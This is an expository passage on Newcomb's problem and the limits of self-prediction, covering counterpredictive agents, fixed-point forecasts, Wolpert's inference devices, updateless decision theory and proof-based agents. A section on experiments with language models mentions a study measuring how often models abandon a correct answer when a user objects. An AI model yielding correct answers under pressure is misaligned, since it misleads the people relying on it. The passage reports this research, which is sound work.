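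Neal treats felt inclinations similarly. He discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices in a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem from their answers to earlier questions. (There was no such program.) 65% took one box. Ahmed suggested that these people may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they already knew what the prediction was based on, and according to EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program detected their inclinations. An inclination makes the act uninformative about the prediction only if the participant thinks the prediction depended on that inclination.

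### When Neal takes one box and when he takes two

When the predictor uses categories, Neal recommends taking both boxes, even if the participant's self-knowledge doesn't make the predictor less accurate. Some common cause must link her choice to the choices of the people in the predictor's data, such as a book they have all read, a shared ancestry or a way of thinking learned at school. He thinks that if she knew what the link was, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible link, she should also take both when she doesn't know what the link is.

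He supports this with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people take one box, and otherwise fills none. A participant who knows that 80% of people choose the same way, but not which way, can take her own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so under EDT she should take one box. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual taunt that one-boxers are richer doesn't apply.

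Ahmed denies that what one should do without the information follows from what one should do with it. The participant's act is a sign of what the box contains before she learns about the link, but not afterwards. He considers these different problems that may have different answers, and holds that assuming otherwise amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong.

John Pollock had used a similar argument in 2010, with a genetic test that reveals the participant's type after the predictor has filled the boxes. He claimed that everyone would take both boxes after seeing the result, whatever it was, and concluded that nobody should pay $500 for the test. What EDT says about the test depends on what taking it would reveal. In the type model, if people who take the test are no more likely than others to be one-boxers, taking it and then both boxes is worth

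0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

A follower of EDT would rather take one box untested, for an expected $950,000, and would refuse the test even if it were free. But if 95% of the people who pay for the test are one-boxers, paying for it and then taking both boxes is worth an expected $951,000 − $500 = $950,500, so she should buy it. Either result is awkward for EDT, because she would be avoiding or buying information about money already in place when she could take both boxes without it.

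Sjölander considers the question from the position of a policy-maker choosing which theory to teach a whole population. With the usual prizes, teaching everyone EDT makes them richer than teaching everyone CDT if it lowers the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than one in a thousand. A predictor who relies on age and education wouldn't notice the change, so the population would do better with CDT. A predictor who can detect a decision theory's effects on eye movements or brain activity might notice, and EDT could then do better. A two-boxer can accept this comparison because it only concerns which type it is better to be.

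Neal recommends taking one box only when the predictor is almost perfect. He thinks such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, in which case she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. He argues that causal decision theory (CDT) then also favours taking one box.

He also describes a problem in which knowing someone's type reveals very little about her choice. In Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the other box is empty, and the participant must afterwards bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose a causal decision theorist plans to bet that the predictor was wrong. If she takes one box, she gets $75 whatever the forecast was. If she takes both, she gets $175 if the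 predictor forecast one-boxing and loses $25 otherwise. So she prefers two boxes while she thinks the predictor probably forecast one-boxing, but once she leans towards taking two, she thinks it probably forecast two-boxing and prefers one box instead.

Neal imagines an agent with a button that switches her choice between one box and two. A bell rings ten minutes before her choice becomes final, but she has no clock and can't tell to within a few seconds when the time will run out. She keeps pressing the button, and spends about half the time on each option. Her final choice may depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner. She may be certain that she follows CDT, and a predictor who sorts people into categories may know it too, but neither can tell from this how many boxes she will take.

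## Whether complete self-prediction is possible

Neal's agent with the button can't say which option she will end on, because expecting to take either one gives her a reason to take the other. An agent that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do is in the same position, even with no money at stake. Nobody can announce a correct prediction to such a *counterpredictive agent*.

It is easy to build an agent that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is not random, and an onlooker who knows which prediction it is about to receive can work out what it will do. But a person whose own prediction goes into the box is sure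 to be wrong, however well they know its wiring.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who wants to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove the map wrong. More information about the builders won't help, because the route depends partly on the map.

A person who predicts her own choice while she can still change it both makes the prediction and decides whether it comes true. Whether she can predict correctly depends on how she responds to her own predictions, and few people always do the opposite of what they predict.

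### When an announced probability can be accurate

A forecaster can often avoid the difficulty by announcing a probability instead of a definite prediction. Let p be the announced probability that an agent will perform some act, and let f(p) be the actual chance that the agent performs it after hearing p. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic ones, showed that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response to forecasts is continuous (has no sudden jumps). In the simplest case, the forecast p and the outcome that follows its publication, f(p), are both numbers from 0 to 1. The difference f(p) − p is then at least 0 when p is 0, and at most 0 when p is 1. Because the difference has no jumps, it must equal 0 at some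 value of p, and a forecast of that value is accurate.

Suppose the diner is slightly contrary and her chance of ordering the red after hearing a forecast of p is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the waiter announces 80%, her chance falls to 40%. If he announces about 53%, her chance is also about 53%, and the forecast is accurate even though it influenced her.

A forecaster may have no accurate prediction to announce to someone whose behaviour changes abruptly at a certain announced probability. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell imagines a rebel called Bob and a machine that is 99% accurate about him when he hasn't seen its predictions. Bob doesn't do something if he hears that its probability is 50% or more, and does it if he hears a lower probability. So f(p), the probability that he acts after hearing p, is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, and it never equals p. The least inaccurate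 announcement is 50%, after which Bob is certain not to act.

A fixed point would exist again if Bob's chance of acting changed gradually with the announced probability. Suppose it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. An announcement of exactly 0.5 is then accurate, but it is no help in predicting which act he will perform. A small error would also make the announcement far from accurate, since announcing 0.495 would make him 75% likely to act. The theorem guarantees that an accurate probability exists, but not that it is informative or easy to find.

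The man in Damascus resembles Bob, because CDT recommends going when his credence that he will go is below 7/16 and staying when it is above. His equilibrium credence of 7/16 is an accurate prediction only if he has a 7/16 chance of going, and nothing in CDT gives him that chance.

### Predictions that an agent could accept

Several writers have argued that self-prediction must fail for every agent, not only for contrary ones. In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics, where earlier events determine later ones, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. According to Takács, Popper based this argument on Gödel's work. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot answer some questions about itself, so a machine that works by deduction cannot answer some questions about its own later calculations. Popper also compared the machine to Tristram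 Shandy, the fictional narrator who takes longer to write about his life than to live it. A machine that tried to record its own state completely would also have to record the making of the record.

Both of Popper's points concern only complete self-prediction. The questions a machine can't answer need not include whether it will take one box, and it can often predict a choice without recording its whole state. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, calls parts of a later version of Popper's argument formally meaningless.

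Donald MacKay's 1960 argument is about whether a person ought to believe a prediction of her own choice. It can be set out in five steps.

1. What a person believes makes a difference to the state of her brain.
2. A scientist examines her brain and calculates what she will choose. The calculation is correct for her brain as it is now, before she has heard the prediction.
3. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer be correct.
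4. The scientist could look for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But that prediction describes a brain she doesn't have yet, and it might be false if she ignored it.
5. So until she decides, no prediction has an unconditional claim to her assent. She would not be making a mistake if she rejected it.

In step 4, the scientist is looking for a fixed point, and MacKay's conclusion holds even if one exists. MacKay also claims that a prediction can't allow for the effect of the person's learning it. Wolpert objects that control engineers have methods for allowing for such effects. This is a fair objection to the claim as MacKay worded it, but the five steps don't depend on that claim.

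MacKay's argument assumes that believing the prediction could change the choice. Someone who can have $5 or $10 will take the $10 whether or not she believes a prediction that she will. If she rejected that prediction, she would be wrong. The argument therefore applies to choices that can be changed by what the person expects. Many easy choices remain predictable, even by the person making them.

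### Forecasting a decision before making it

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that an agent can't in general find out what it will decide faster than by deciding. He uses a proof method called diagonalization, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied to computing time in 1965.

Suppose we number all programs that answer yes or no to a problem within some time limit, counting a failure to answer as a no. Suppose also that some method could forecast, within the same time limit, the answer any of these programs will give to any problem.

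1. Write a program G that takes a number k, uses the method to forecast what program k will answer to problem k, and gives the opposite answer.
2. Reversing an answer takes practically no time, so G also finishes within the limit. It is therefore on the list, as program g.
3. Give G the problem numbered g. G now forecasts its own answer and gives the opposite one.
4. The forecast is therefore wrong, although the method was supposed to be right about every program.

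Any method that correctly predicts what every program will do must sometimes take longer than running the program. Without a time limit, the argument becomes a version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than simply deciding, and he thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics determines what they do.

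As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) sets it out, the proof rules out only a forecasting function that predicts the answers of all deciders for all inputs. A method that works for most deciders, or for one decider most of the time, is still possible. Lloyd accepts that some decisions are predictable and that better methods can fail less and less often, though none will be perfect. G is also an unusual program, a counterpredictive agent that makes its own predictions.

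Lloyd's proof leaves open the possibility of predicting one's own choice from past choices. For years he and his wife ate at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife already knew what he would order. She didn't have to simulate his deliberation because she remembered his past orders, and he could have used the same evidence to predict his choice.

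Ismael finds Lloyd's argument peculiar for another reason. She argues that a faster method of calculation wouldn't guarantee a correct prediction, because you could do something else once you saw the result. Even solving Turing's problem wouldn't change that. Her objection holds for anyone who might change their mind in this way. But an agent that doesn't want to surprise itself may still be unable to finish the calculation in time, as with a long sum, and Lloyd's argument comes closer to explaining that failure.

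### Devices that predict themselves and one another

Wolpert's own results apply however fast or powerful the predictor is. He defines an "inference device" as anything that can be set up in various ways and that reaches a yes-or-no conclusion, such as a computer that makes predictions, a scientist with a measuring instrument, or a recording that someone consults. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. In each history u, the device has a setup X(u) and a conclusion Y(u). The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

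No device can infer its own conclusion. If a device is asked "Will your conclusion be no?", concluding yes makes the correct answer no, and concluding no makes the correct answer yes.

The troublesome question can also be about the state of the whole universe. Wolpert imagines a computer in a deterministic universe that makes a prediction at noon about one o'clock. The laws of physics determine which states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the computer displays "yes" at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state outside this set. The correct answer is yes only if the computer doesn't display "yes". The computer will fail however long it has to run, even if someone has typed the correct answer into its program.

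Two separate devices can't infer each other either, if each can be in any of its setups whatever the setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices "distinguishable". If they could infer each other, some setup of the first would guarantee that its conclusion matched the second's, and some setup of the second would guarantee that its conclusion was the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a history in which both of these setups occur, and in that history the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different. Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can fix the other's setup and predict the conclusion it will then reach. *Physical limits of inference* and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) both state that no two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they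 are distinguishable.

The same conflict arises in rock-paper-scissors. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two players both want to win and can each predict the other better than chance, the result may be a paradox like that of "This sentence is not true".

Wolpert's theorems assume very little about physics or computing, but they set a high standard, since a device must be guaranteed to answer every relevant question correctly. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, and he remarks that the limits are often irrelevant in practice. For example, a person who can't correctly answer "Is your answer to this question no?" may still know what she will order for dinner.

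### Fitting a self-model inside the agent

An agent that never reacts to its own predictions might still be too small to hold a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" describes an agent called Emmy who is part of the world she reasons about. A complete model of Emmy would be as big as Emmy and leave her no room for anything else.

This assumes that the model stores every detail separately. But a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. One line can describe a memory that contains a million zeros. A program's code is also a compact description of how the program works, and the program can use quining to refer to all of that code.

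However, compression only works on things with some regularity. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. Fewer than one state in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the state itself. An agent that has learned a great deal about an irregular world will have a memory full of details that it can't summarize without losing some of them. To find out what all those details will be in an hour, it has to run a calculation, which takes up memory and changes what the agent is trying to describe, just as Tristram Shandy's life gets longer while he writes his autobiography.

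An agent that uses most of its memory seems unable to model itself completely, but it may need only a small part of such a model to predict a choice. Lloyd notes that simulating a decision process may be considerably simpler than simulating the whole decider. For example, a program with a billion bits of memory may choose between two bills with one line of code that compares their values, 5 and 10, and that line is enough to predict the choice.

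A small or well-understood agent may also be unable to predict itself. Lloyd's example is a thermostat, which is too simple to model anything, though any more capable machine could predict its behaviour completely. A program that follows the chicken rule can have access to its whole code and still be unable to prove what it will do. So comparing an agent's size with the size of its self-model is a poor guide to whether it can predict a particular choice.

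### Which assumption to give up

Askell reduces the case of Bob and the machine to three assumptions.

- Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: there is a process that, when it receives a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: the rebellious process can run with the predicting process as its source of predictions.

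Prediction, Rebellion and Co-implementation can't all be true. People usually take Turing's result about programs that never finish to refute its version of Prediction. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather before his father is conceived, people usually give up Rebellion and say that the traveller would somehow fail. Few people give up Co-implementation, because the machine would then have to break down, or print nonsense, every time the researchers tried to show Bob its prediction.

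Takács goes further and concludes from the paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed in 1814 that an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle could calculate the entire future. If determinism implied that a being *inside* the world could do this and announce the results, Ismael's box would refute determinism, because no announcement about its lights can be correct.

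Ismael replies that determinism doesn't imply this. The laws fix the future only given the *total* state of the world. In Newton's physics, however many past events you list, the laws allow for another object that isn't on the list and whose pull changes what happens next. You would also have to know that your list was complete, and no observer inside the world can establish that by collecting more facts.

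According to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have affected you or what you know only if its light could have reached you by now. An event an hour from now can depend on a flash of light that arrives in half an hour, and nothing here can detect that flash before it arrives. So an event can follow by law from its own past even if it doesn't follow from anything a predictor could have known an hour before.

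This reply preserves determinism but doesn't give the main reason predictions about the box fail. A predictor could shield the box from almost every outside influence, know everything relevant except what it was itself about to announce, and still fail. Ismael's second point better explains that case. The announcement is one of the causes of the flash, so to predict the flash, the predictor must first predict its own prediction. It must then revise that prediction and predict the revised one. Ismael calls these interaction effects. They are negligible in forecasting tides but matter a great deal in elections and stock markets, where people act on each other's forecasts.

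The same effects can make a prediction come true. Suppose someone asks a machine, "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer it displays will be correct, so it can display whichever answer has the results it prefers. Ismael thinks that a person who asks herself what she will decide is in this position, because whatever she settles on will be correct. This resembles the "epistemic freedom" that Joyce took from Velleman, though Ismael applies it to decisions and allows more doubt about acts. A person can be surer of raising her hand a second from now than of how much she will exercise this month, because she is prone to failures of will.

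Askell considers giving up Prediction and calls the resulting view "deliberation limits prediction". On this view, if an agent is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. The view is weaker than Levi's thesis in that it allows an agent to predict many of her own choices while deliberating, but stronger in that it also covers other people's predictions about her.

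The limit applies only to predictions that reach the agent or otherwise affect what she does. If the researchers know what the machine is about to tell Bob and keep quiet, they can predict his act perfectly. Askell seems to accept this, and suggests that it might not be surprising if accurate prediction is often impossible when the prediction affects the agent's choice.

Askell thinks Rebellion is easier to deny if Bob is predicting himself. After he intends to do something and before he does it, he may be unable to avoid predicting it accurately, in which case he can never rebel against that prediction. On Ismael's account this would be normal, because his last prediction would be his decision. Bob's earlier predictions could still be wrong, and he might have a sensible reason for making them wrong. Joyce thought it absurd to reason from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this", but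 Askell notes that someone who enjoys defying predictions can reasonably take them into account.

### Self-prediction in Newcomb's problem

None of these results rules out an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) repeat the claim that every prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, but say that this doesn't resolve the paradox. In their version, as in the usual one, the forecast is hidden in a closed box when you choose, so even someone who always defies announced predictions doesn't know which choice would defy it.

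An agent facing Newcomb's problem knows her own prediction of her choice, so she can respond to it. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she will take both boxes whatever she predicts, so the only accurate prediction is that she will take both. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and the predictor is reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, she will take one box. She has to leave some probability of taking both, because EDT calculates the expected value of an act by dividing by the act's probability, which can't be zero. But that probability can be as small as she likes, so she can correctly predict with near certainty that she will take one box.

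So neither theory makes a participant in Newcomb's problem resemble Bob. But in Death in Damascus and the insurance problem, the payoffs do make a follower of CDT resemble him.

A contrary temperament could have the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a woman takes both boxes whenever she predicts that she will take one, and takes one whenever she predicts that she will take both. Her predictions will always be wrong, but a predictor who knew how she responds to them, and which prediction she would make last, could forecast her choice correctly. Keeping the forecast secret may not be enough if she can work it out herself. Michael Scriven introduced counterpredictive behaviour into the debate in 1965. Ismael describes a version of the puzzle by Scriven in which the agent has the predictor's information and simulates the predictor's calculation. The outcome may then depend on which of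 them finishes first.

Someone who does whatever she expects herself to do has the opposite problem. Her predictions always come true, whichever one she makes. In Newcomb's problem, she finds a million if she expects to take one box, but leaves with $1,000 if she expects to take both. Since either prediction would be correct, accuracy gives her no reason to prefer the one with the larger payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, the program that acts on a spurious proof likewise fulfils a bad prediction about itself.

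Demski and Garrabrant add that a predictor who can talk to such an agent can control it by choosing which accurate prediction to announce. But the agent's pattern of responses determines which predictions would be accurate, and the agent can choose that pattern to its advantage. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes, tells the participant its forecast before she chooses, and never announces a forecast that will turn out false.

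| If she hears "one box", she takes | If she hears "two boxes", she takes | Announcements that would be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | "One box" |
| Two | Two | "Two boxes" |
| One | Two | Either |
| Two | One | None |

With the responses in the first row, she is sure to get the million. She has to be ready to take only the opaque box even after hearing "two boxes", when that box would be empty. As with the chicken rule, she never has to do it, because her readiness would make the announcement false. A causal decision theorist will say that once she has heard "one box", she should take both, but if she would do that, the predictor can't tell her "one box".

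## What an outside predictor can know that the agent cannot

A contrary woman does the opposite of any forecast of her choice that she knows about, so her own predictions always fail. A predictor that keeps its forecast from her can still be right, even if it knows nothing that she doesn't. Secrecy gives it no such advantage over someone who doesn't react to forecasts. A predictor may also have better evidence than the agent, control over what the agent learns, and more computing power or stronger axioms, and these advantages can matter even when the agent isn't contrary.

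### Better evidence

Hájek argued that the agent has evidence nobody else has, such as a slight leaning that only she can detect. But a predictor with a brain scanner may have evidence that she lacks. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) considers a player who believes that the predictor applies Bayes' theorem to all of her data plus some that she lacks. Hoang proves that whether one-boxing is best for her depends on her prior beliefs about the additional data.

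For example, suppose the predictor has one extra item about the player, which is either her blood type or a brain scan. Blood type has nothing to do with how people choose, so in that case the box is 50% likely to be full whichever act she performs. With the scan, the forecast is right 90% of the time. If s is her credence that the predictor has the scan, and her act is no evidence about which item it has, EDT assigns these values:

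One-boxing: (0.5 + 0.4s) × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + (0.5 − 0.4s) × $1,000,000

One-boxing is better when $800,000 × s is more than $1,000, which means s is above 1 in 800. So a follower of EDT should take one box even if she only faintly suspects that the predictor has relevant evidence she lacks. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever she suspects.

### Experiments on language models

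Researchers have compared the predictions that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make about their own behavior with those of outside predictors. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues treated introspection as a model's ability to predict itself better than an outside predictor with the same information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's models could do this after special training, but may have done it by simulating their usual computation.

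Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models that had no such training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words better continued a text, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned. After allowing for similarity between models, they found no sign that a model's answers tracked its own probabilities better than those of other models.

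In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had a record of their own behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. An outside model with the same record did better, at 0.28. Training models on such records improved some self-predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

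*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that planted concepts in models' internal activity. The best models detected and named the concepts about 20% of the time, but the experiment did not include an outside predictor.

No model in these experiments predicted a choice that it was still making. The results bear on whether an agent knows its type or its internal states, but they can't show whether a deliberating agent knows more than an onlooker about how its deliberation will end.

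### Choosing what to reveal

A predictor that speaks to the agent gives up the advantage of secrecy but may gain some control over what the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant see this as an old problem returning. The chicken rule and random exploration limit what an agent can find out about its own choice, but a predictor can tell the agent whichever parts of the missing information it chooses.

A predictor that announces its forecast can steer the agent's choice only if more than one forecast would come true when announced. Whether more than one would depends on how the agent would respond to each announcement.

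A version of Newcomb's problem by the computer scientist Gary Drescher shows how much an agent's pattern of responses can be worth. The boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the large one is full before you choose. The predictor works out what you would do if you saw the million, and puts it there only if you would then take only the large box. You have four possible patterns of response to seeing the box full or empty.

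| If you see the million, you take | If you see an empty box, you take | The predictor leaves the large box | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One | Two | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two | One | Empty | $0 |
| Two | Two | Empty | $1,000 |

Even the contrary pattern in the third row causes no paradox. The predictor correctly forecasts what you would do if you saw the million, although you never see it and end up taking only the empty box.

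CDT and EDT both recommend the pattern in the last row. Once you can see the million, your act is no longer evidence about it, so EDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. A predictor that knows you follow either theory therefore leaves out the million, and you get $1,000. If you follow EDT in the ordinary problem, you can expect about a million, so you lose nearly all of it when you can see the boxes' contents and learn the prediction before choosing.

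The best pattern of responses also depends on what the predictor is predicting. Suppose it puts the million in the box if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it empty. Someone with the contrary pattern, who would take one box if it were empty and both if it were full, would then find the million, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. An agent therefore needs to know something about the predictor's method, as well as about herself, to choose her responses well.

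Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which an agent's pattern of responses matters even though nobody announces a forecast of its choice. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. He can't see Alice's face from the next room, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

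Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the deal, she would want to commit to hiding whatever card she gets.

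Alice has better evidence than Bob, since she has seen the card. Bob knows only her decision procedure, but if she follows the obvious reasoning, he can work out the card from that. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) does whatever would have seemed wisest before she looked, so in Alice's place she would keep the card hidden. For the same reason, she would take one box when she can see the million.

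### When the agent can compute the forecast

In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem that defeats the usual version of UDT, which theorists had hoped would handle predictors of every kind. The problem is called "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The boxes are opaque again. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it has a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows UDT and has enough power to simulate the predictor completely.

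1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what it forecast.
2. The agent now has a proof of the forecast, so it gives the forecast probability 1 whichever act it considers.
3. With the contents of the box settled, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculations in detail, but it can foresee steps 1 to 3. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
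5. The agent gets $1,000, just as its simulation showed.

The predictor can foresee the agent's choice even though the agent treats the forecast as independent of that choice, because the agent's treatment of the forecast is one of the facts the predictor uses. Both predict correctly, but the agent loses a million dollars because it has enough computing power to work out the forecast. A weaker agent that couldn't do this could have recognized that its choice and the forecast would match, and taken one box.

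UDT succeeds with transparent boxes but fails here because the agent computes the forecast instead of seeing it. UDT tells an agent to set aside its observations when it chooses how to respond to each possible observation, so seeing the million doesn't change its choice. But the agent still uses every mathematical fact it can prove, and a program that can simulate the predictor can prove what the forecast is.

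### Two formal versions

Researchers later made the problem precise by giving the agent and the predictor different axioms. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves about programs is true, but PA can't prove the same about ZFC.

The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes two, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent looks for a proof that some act would bring it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. Benson-Tilsen recommended starting with the highest payoff as a precaution against spurious proofs.

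| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proofs | ZFC, up to a fixed length | PA, of any length |
| Predictor's proofs | PA, of any length | ZFC, up to a fixed length |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent that uses ZFC succeeds because it can prove the sentence "I take one box if and only if PA proves that I take one box". The proof has two halves:

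- If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does, because ZFC proves that PA is right about such things.
- If the agent takes one box, then PA can prove it. The agent's search has a fixed limit, so a proof in PA can go through the program step by step until it produces its output.

The agent therefore knows that the opaque box is full if it takes one box and empty if it takes two. Assuming ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any act brings $1,001,000, because no act does. It then finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so it takes one box. PA proves that the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills the opaque box.

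If the agent and the predictor exchange axioms and limits, the predictor's search now has a fixed length, so the agent can go through it step by step in PA and prove what the box contains. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. It checks that payoff first, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent finds no proof that any act brings $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but it does find a proof that taking both brings $1,000, so it again takes both. There is a short proof in ZFC that the agent two-boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

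The successful agent can prove that the forecast will match its act, but it can't work out the forecast before it acts. The unsuccessful agent can work out the forecast, but because it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, it has no proof that the forecast would have been different if it had chosen differently.

The unsuccessful agent also proves that one-boxing would bring it $0. This is true because the box is empty, but the box is empty only because the agent takes both. The proof has some of the circularity of the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. This weakens one possible defense of the agent, that nobody should rely on a predictor whose axioms might be inconsistent.

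Nobody could search through every proof in PA. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* replaces these searches with imaginary devices like Slepnev's halting oracle and reaches the same two results by the same arguments.

In the second case, the predictor and the agent can't both have the predictor's advantage. If two such systems each proved that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent, for reasons related to Löb's theorem. So at most one of them can trust the other's proofs. An agent with the weaker axioms can't make up for this by computing for longer, since the long computation is what reveals the forecast.

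### Choosing a policy first

An agent that foresaw this might decide not to simulate the predictor. Vladimir Nesov, who proposed the chicken rule, suggested that the agent decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. If brief reasoning leads the agent to take one box, a weak predictor can follow that reasoning and fill the box.

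The agent could also simulate the predictor and ignore the result, because the harm comes from using the forecast. Its policy would be to take one box whatever it later proves about the contents, much as Alice's is to hide her card whatever it turns out to be. A causal decision theorist will object that this agent can prove the million is there and still refuse another $1,000.

Someone who accepts the policy must still say when the agent should adopt it. Finding a good policy takes some thought, but too much thought reveals the forecast or takes longer than the predictor will wait. A related puzzle, the limited predictor problem, shows how difficult this can be for a program that chooses by searching for proofs. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will two-box.

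Suppose N is a random number of about a trillion. Such a number usually has no description much shorter than its 40 binary digits. Any proof about the agent's payoffs must refer to the predictor's program, which contains N, so the proof must be longer than 40 digits. An agent that tries every possible proof in order of length must go through about 1.1 trillion 40-digit strings before it reaches any longer ones. By then the predictor has stopped and left the box empty. A larger random N doesn't help, because each extra digit doubles both the predictor's limit and the number of strings the agent must try.

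The agent can succeed if N is very large but easy to describe, such as 10^10^10^10, because the relevant proof can then be short enough to find in time. The agent also has to count its steps to prove that it will finish before the limit, so in effect it chooses how long to think as well as what to do.

A program containing only the instruction "take one box" would solve almost every version of this puzzle but be useless for anything else. If the transparent box held the million and the opaque box at most $1,000, the program would leave the million behind. A sensible agent therefore has to read the amounts before it settles on a policy, but must stop before it computes the forecast. In chess, the agent would do better to keep calculating. It has to do some thinking to know which kind of problem it faces, and nobody has found a general rule for how much.

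Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar difficulty for UDT as a whole. Following the policy that an agent's earlier self would have chosen makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation. But an embedded agent sometimes has to consider possibilities that had never occurred to it, so its earlier self didn't know enough to choose for it. They call the combination of UDT with logical uncertainty "logical updatelessness" and list it among the major open problems in decision theory.

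### Whether a predictable agent has a choice to make

Some people deny that Newcomb's problem contains a decision. They argue that if you are free, you can fool the predictor, so you should take both boxes. If you can't fool it however hard you try, you aren't free, and you can only hope that you turn out to be a one-boxer.

The words "however hard you try" matter because predictability alone doesn't show that someone lacks a choice. Lloyd's wife always knew that he would order the chile rellenos, but he had never tried to surprise her. If he had bet a large sum that he could surprise her and lost every night for a month, we might begin to doubt that the order was up to him.

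By that standard, the predictor's success with one-boxers shows very little. A one-boxer has no wish to prove the predictor wrong, since she gets her million only if it is right about her. A two-boxer has a reason to want it to be wrong, because she leaves with $1,001,000 if it mistakes her for a one-boxer. The predictor's record shows that it rarely makes this mistake, but not that two-boxers couldn't have taken one box. A participant could make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin, although in Nozick's version the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects her to do that.

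A more radical form of the objection is that the agent has nothing left to decide if physical laws or a program's code already determine the choice. But the choice still comes about through the agent's deliberation, even if somebody else could have calculated the result. Similarly, a pupil who needs to know 17 × 23 still has to do the multiplication, even though the product was 391 before anyone worked it out.

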